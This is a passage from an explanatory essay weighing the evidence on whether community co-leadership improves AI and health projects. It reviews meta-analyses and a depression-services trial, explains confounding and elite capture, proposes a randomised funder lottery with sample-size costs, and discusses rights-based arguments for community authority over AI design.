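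The effect on health behaviour, such as breastfeeding or giving up smoking, was 0.33. In other words, about 63% of participants did better than the average person in the comparison group. The effect on health itself, such as weight or cholesterol, was smaller, at 0.16. O’Mara-Eves and colleagues also divided the results for behaviour by how the community had taken part:

| Role of the community | Effect (95% confidence interval) | Number of estimates |
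|---|---|---|
| Identified the need and mobilised itself | 0.31 (0.14 to 0.48) | 17 |
| Collaborated on the design | 0.32 (0.13 to 0.51) | 16 |
| Gave views on the design when consulted | 0.25 (0.12 to 0.38) | 27 |
| Delivered the programme | 0.47 (0.34 to 0.60) | 38 |
| Other, such as little involvement | 0.17 (−0.07 to 0.42) | 7 |

The important comparison for co-leadership is between programmes where the community identified the need and programmes that only consulted the community. The effect was 0.06 larger where the community identified the need, but given the two confidence intervals, the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.15 to 0.27. Letting the community choose the problem might therefore be twice as effective as consultation, equally effective, or somewhat less effective. The differences among all five groups weren't statistically significant either (p = 0.10),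 and O'Mara-Eves and colleagues conclude that the evidence is insufficient to prefer any one model.

The largest effect in the table came from programmes that community members delivered. These studies were much smaller, averaging about 310 people compared with 1,067 where the community had identified the need, and the help was probably more intensive and often one-to-one. Community members can also deliver a programme designed entirely by professionals, so this result supports hiring local people more than it supports giving them a veto.

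Most of the 131 studies compared a programme involving community engagement with usual care, a waiting list or another alternative, so the groups differed in more than engagement. In 13 studies, engagement was the only difference, and the average effect was almost the same, at 0.34. This suggests that involving community members can itself improve outcomes. But in the examples O'Mara-Eves and colleagues give, peers and professionals delivered the same material, so the comparison again tests who does the work.

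Benefits may also fade. In the 20 studies that checked behaviour again later, the average effect was 0.09, with an interval that included zero, but the results varied too much for this average to mean much. Fewer than half of the 131 studies were randomised, and 62 had a high risk of bias, but neither randomisation nor risk of bias significantly changed the results. Less precise studies tended to report larger effects, which may mean that small studies with disappointing results went unpublished. O’Mara-Eves and colleagues think they reduced this problem by finding studies through earlier reviews, many of which had looked for unpublished work.

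### Does co-creation itself make the difference?

Two later reviews focus on projects that people helped to create. *Identifying evidence of effectiveness in the co-creation of research* (Halvorsrud, Kucharska and colleagues, 2019) pooled 26 studies, half of them randomised trials. The effect was 0.56 for community functions such as social support, 0.36 for access to health services, 0.25 for physical health and 0.14 for healthy behaviour. For mental health it was 0.12, which could be due to chance. Too few studies had measured long-term effects to pool them.

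They also looked at what the successful projects had in common. Of 18 studies with a significant benefit, 16 had accommodated their partners' needs and priorities, and nine had taken steps towards equality, empowerment or sharing power. But they examined only the successes, so the unsuccessful projects may have shared power just as often. Communities helped with design in 24 of the 26 studies but helped evaluate the results in only three.

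Anieto, Dall and colleagues (2025) reviewed only randomised trials in *The effectiveness of co-created lifestyle interventions in improving health behaviour*. They found 16, with 2,201 participants who had long-term illnesses. Co-created programmes improved health behaviour by 0.49 in the first six months and by 0.21 after that. Most of the trials compared these programmes with usual care or a waiting list. In one Australian trial, people with chronic lung disease received a Fitbit, its app and an exercise game that patients had co-designed, while the comparison group received only the Fitbit and app. The trial tested whether the game helped, but patients might have exercised just as much with a game that professionals designed alone. Anieto and colleagues call for trials in which co-creation is the only difference between the groups.

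Community Partners in Care, a trial of depression services in Los Angeles, came fairly close to testing whether co-leadership causes better outcomes. *Multi-Sector Assessment and Client-Perception of Social Need at Long-Term Follow-Up* describes how researchers randomly assigned 95 agencies, including clinics, homeless services, senior centres and churches, to two ways of using the same toolkit for recognising and treating depression. In one group, each agency received the toolkit and training separately. In the other, agencies met over 18 months to review their progress and improve how they used the toolkit.

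*Study protocol for type II hybrid implementation-effectiveness trial of strategies for depression*, a paper about a later trial in Vietnam, reports that joint planning led to fewer hospitalisations, less homelessness and more depression care in non-traditional settings. According to *Community Interventions to Promote Mental Health and Social Equity*, a 2015 Cochrane review described the joint-planning trial as the only high-quality study of what this kind of coalition-led planning adds. It is the best evidence here for co-leadership because both groups had the same toolkit and the agencies that planned together were chosen at random. But those agencies also had more contact with one another, which could have affected the results regardless of who had the final vote. For example, a clinic might refer more clients to a homeless shelter simply because their staff had met.

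Mansuri and Rao's *Localizing Development* (2013), a World Bank review of roughly 500 studies, found that community involvement in international development brought modest improvements in local infrastructure and the upkeep of shared resources. But both the participants and the people who benefited tended to be richer, better educated and better connected than their neighbours. Outsiders who set up participation for a project can easily encourage this pattern, known as elite capture, by working with whoever comes forward. An AI team that asks for "community leaders" could make the same mistake.

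The effect sizes from these fields, such as changes in smoking habits, can't be converted into effects on AI design decisions, such as the choice of target variable. Local people can probably help get AI systems used, as they do in these fields, since the Indian non-profit's staff who won over wary mothers did much the same job as community health workers. AI projects are also likely to be prone to elite capture, because technical language gives educated participants a further advantage. Whether authority over the design improves results remains largely untested in all of these fields.

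### Why existing projects are hard to compare

A researcher could collect 100 finished AI projects and compare those that were co-led with the rest, but the result might be badly misleading. Organisations that are able to co-lead usually have more staff, and staff help a project to survive whoever is in charge. Suppose half of all projects with well-staffed organisations reach deployment and a tenth of those with small ones do, and that co-leadership makes no difference to either:

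| | Co-led | Not co-led |
|---|---|---|
| Projects with well-staffed organisations | 30, of which 15 deployed | 10, of which 5 deployed |
| Projects with small organisations | 10, of which 1 deployed | 50, of which 5 deployed |
| Total deployed | 16 of 40 (40%) | 10 of 60 (17%) |

Co-leadership could appear to more than double the chance of deployment even if it had no effect, if an organisation's size affected both. A researcher could remove this error by comparing organisations of similar size, but would also need to account for money, experience, the engineers' skill and the age of the partnership, and projects rarely record all of these.

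The difficulty of the problem can distort the comparison in the same way that staffing does, if organisations with easy problems are more likely to get authority. But an organisation may also use its authority to choose an easier problem or a simpler method, as the one behind the election misinformation tool seems to have done. In that case the easier problem is part of how co-leadership works, and comparing only equally difficult projects would remove some of the benefit. Distinguishing these cases requires a record of what the partners intended before they divided up the decisions.

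Publication bias can also distort the comparison. If charities that lead a project are less likely than universities to write up a failure, co-led projects will look better simply because more of their failures go unpublished.

### A study that a funder could run

A funder with more good applicants than money could avoid most of these problems by holding a lottery. The OpenAI Foundation's first open round drew nearly 3,000 applications for 208 grants, so finding enough applicants should be possible. The study might go like this:

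1. Each community organisation applies with a technology team and states its aim in ordinary words, such as "fewer families lose their homes". It doesn't have to name a target variable or commit to using AI.
2. The funder rejects unsuitable applications and groups the rest by the organisation's size and the type of problem.
3. Within each group, a random draw gives half of the partnerships a co-led planning phase and half an advisory one. Both last six months, with the same budget and number of meetings. In the co-led half, the organisation has a binding say over the problem, the target and whether to build anything. In the advisory half, the technology team listens and then decides.
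4. All the partnerships receive the same grant to carry out their plan, even if the plan is to do without AI.
5. Two years after the grant ends, assessors who don't know which partnerships were co-led judge how far each has come towards its stated aim.

A cheaper trial would give randomly chosen applicants a co-led planning phase and let the others start work on the usual terms. A funder could use the results to decide whether to pay for such a phase, but could not separate the effect of authority from the effects of extra time and money.

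Before the draw, the funder should publish the outcomes it will measure. Deployment would be a poor main outcome, because a partnership that sensibly spent its grant on more home visits instead of deploying a system would count as a failure. The funder should still record it, along with staff hours, any harm, and what the end beneficiaries think of the result. The analysis should include partnerships that collapse, or it will leave out failures, as published accounts do. Someone should also record who decided what, because if the engineers in the advisory half nearly always follow the organisation's wishes, the two halves will have received much the same treatment.

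The long wait is necessary because the effects of an AI system often appear only after lengthy use, as *Reconfiguring Participatory Design to Resist AI Realism* (2024) points out. The paper therefore recommends setting up ways to hold developers to account before development starts, and both halves of the study could do this.

The number of partnerships a study needs depends on the size of the effect. If 20% of advisory projects achieved their aim, the study would need about 82 partnerships in each half, or 164 in all, to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 40% under co-leadership. At $250,000 each, including the planning phase, the grants would total $41 million, almost exactly what the OpenAI Foundation awarded in that first round. Detecting a rise to only 30% would take nearly 600 partnerships and about $147 million. A single funder could probably afford to detect the larger effect,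 but several would probably have to pool their grants to detect the smaller one.

### A right to decide, whatever the results

Some people would object to the lottery because they think the people affected by a system are entitled to authority, and the lottery withholds it from half of the organisations. *Participatory Approaches in AI Development and Governance* (2024) separates practical reasons for participation, such as information that improves the system, from normative ones, such as a fairer process. A trial can test the practical reasons, but a disappointing result wouldn't refute the normative ones, just as bad policies from elected governments don't refute people's right to vote.

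Mushkani and colleagues offer four arguments for a right to AI, and these depend on results to different degrees:

- Democratic legitimacy: people should have a say in decisions that affect the public. This would survive a trial in which co-led projects did no better than others.
- Pluralism: models that generalise from large datasets may miss the values of minorities, so minorities should help to govern them. This is partly a prediction that their involvement will produce systems that reflect them better, and researchers could test it.
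- Independent thought: a few owners of AI systems could narrow the range of ideas that people meet. Whether local participation would prevent this is also partly a question of fact.
- Data: communities produce the data that AI depends on, so they should share control over it. This doesn't depend on whether the resulting model is any good.

Mushkani's thesis adds two reasons to speak of rights, not just good practice. A right sets a minimum that doesn't depend on an organisation's goodwill, and it gives people standing to object. Both matter most when people can't easily opt out, as with a city's public services. They matter less for a chatbot that a tenant can ignore, but she may be unable to avoid a model that ranks her household by risk.

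The difficult part of the rights view is deciding who holds the right. A model that predicts evictions affects landlords as well as tenants, but few people would want landlords to share control of it. The thesis emphasises groups that face disproportionate burdens, which favours the tenants, but somebody still has to weigh the two groups' claims. Even if the tenants have a right to decide, their organisation can't claim it for them unless they have some control over the organisation.

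Results can also limit a community's right to co-lead. Patients who took no part in designing a diagnostic tool could die if it misses their illness, and their interests count as much as those of the people who helped design it. Mushkani and colleagues accept this for fields such as health care and aviation, where they suggest that communities shape the values and objectives while specialists guide the technical details.

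The thesis answers the objection that participation is too expensive by comparing its cost with the consequences of harmful systems, including lost public trust and later repairs. But that comparison favours participation only if participation prevents some of the harm, and nobody has tested whether it does. Someone who relies on the right alone has to argue that authority is worth paying for even if the system turns out no better. If the proposed study found no difference, a funder with purely practical aims could reasonably go back to paying for advice, while one who accepted the right would keep the organisation's vote and look for a cheaper way to exercise it.
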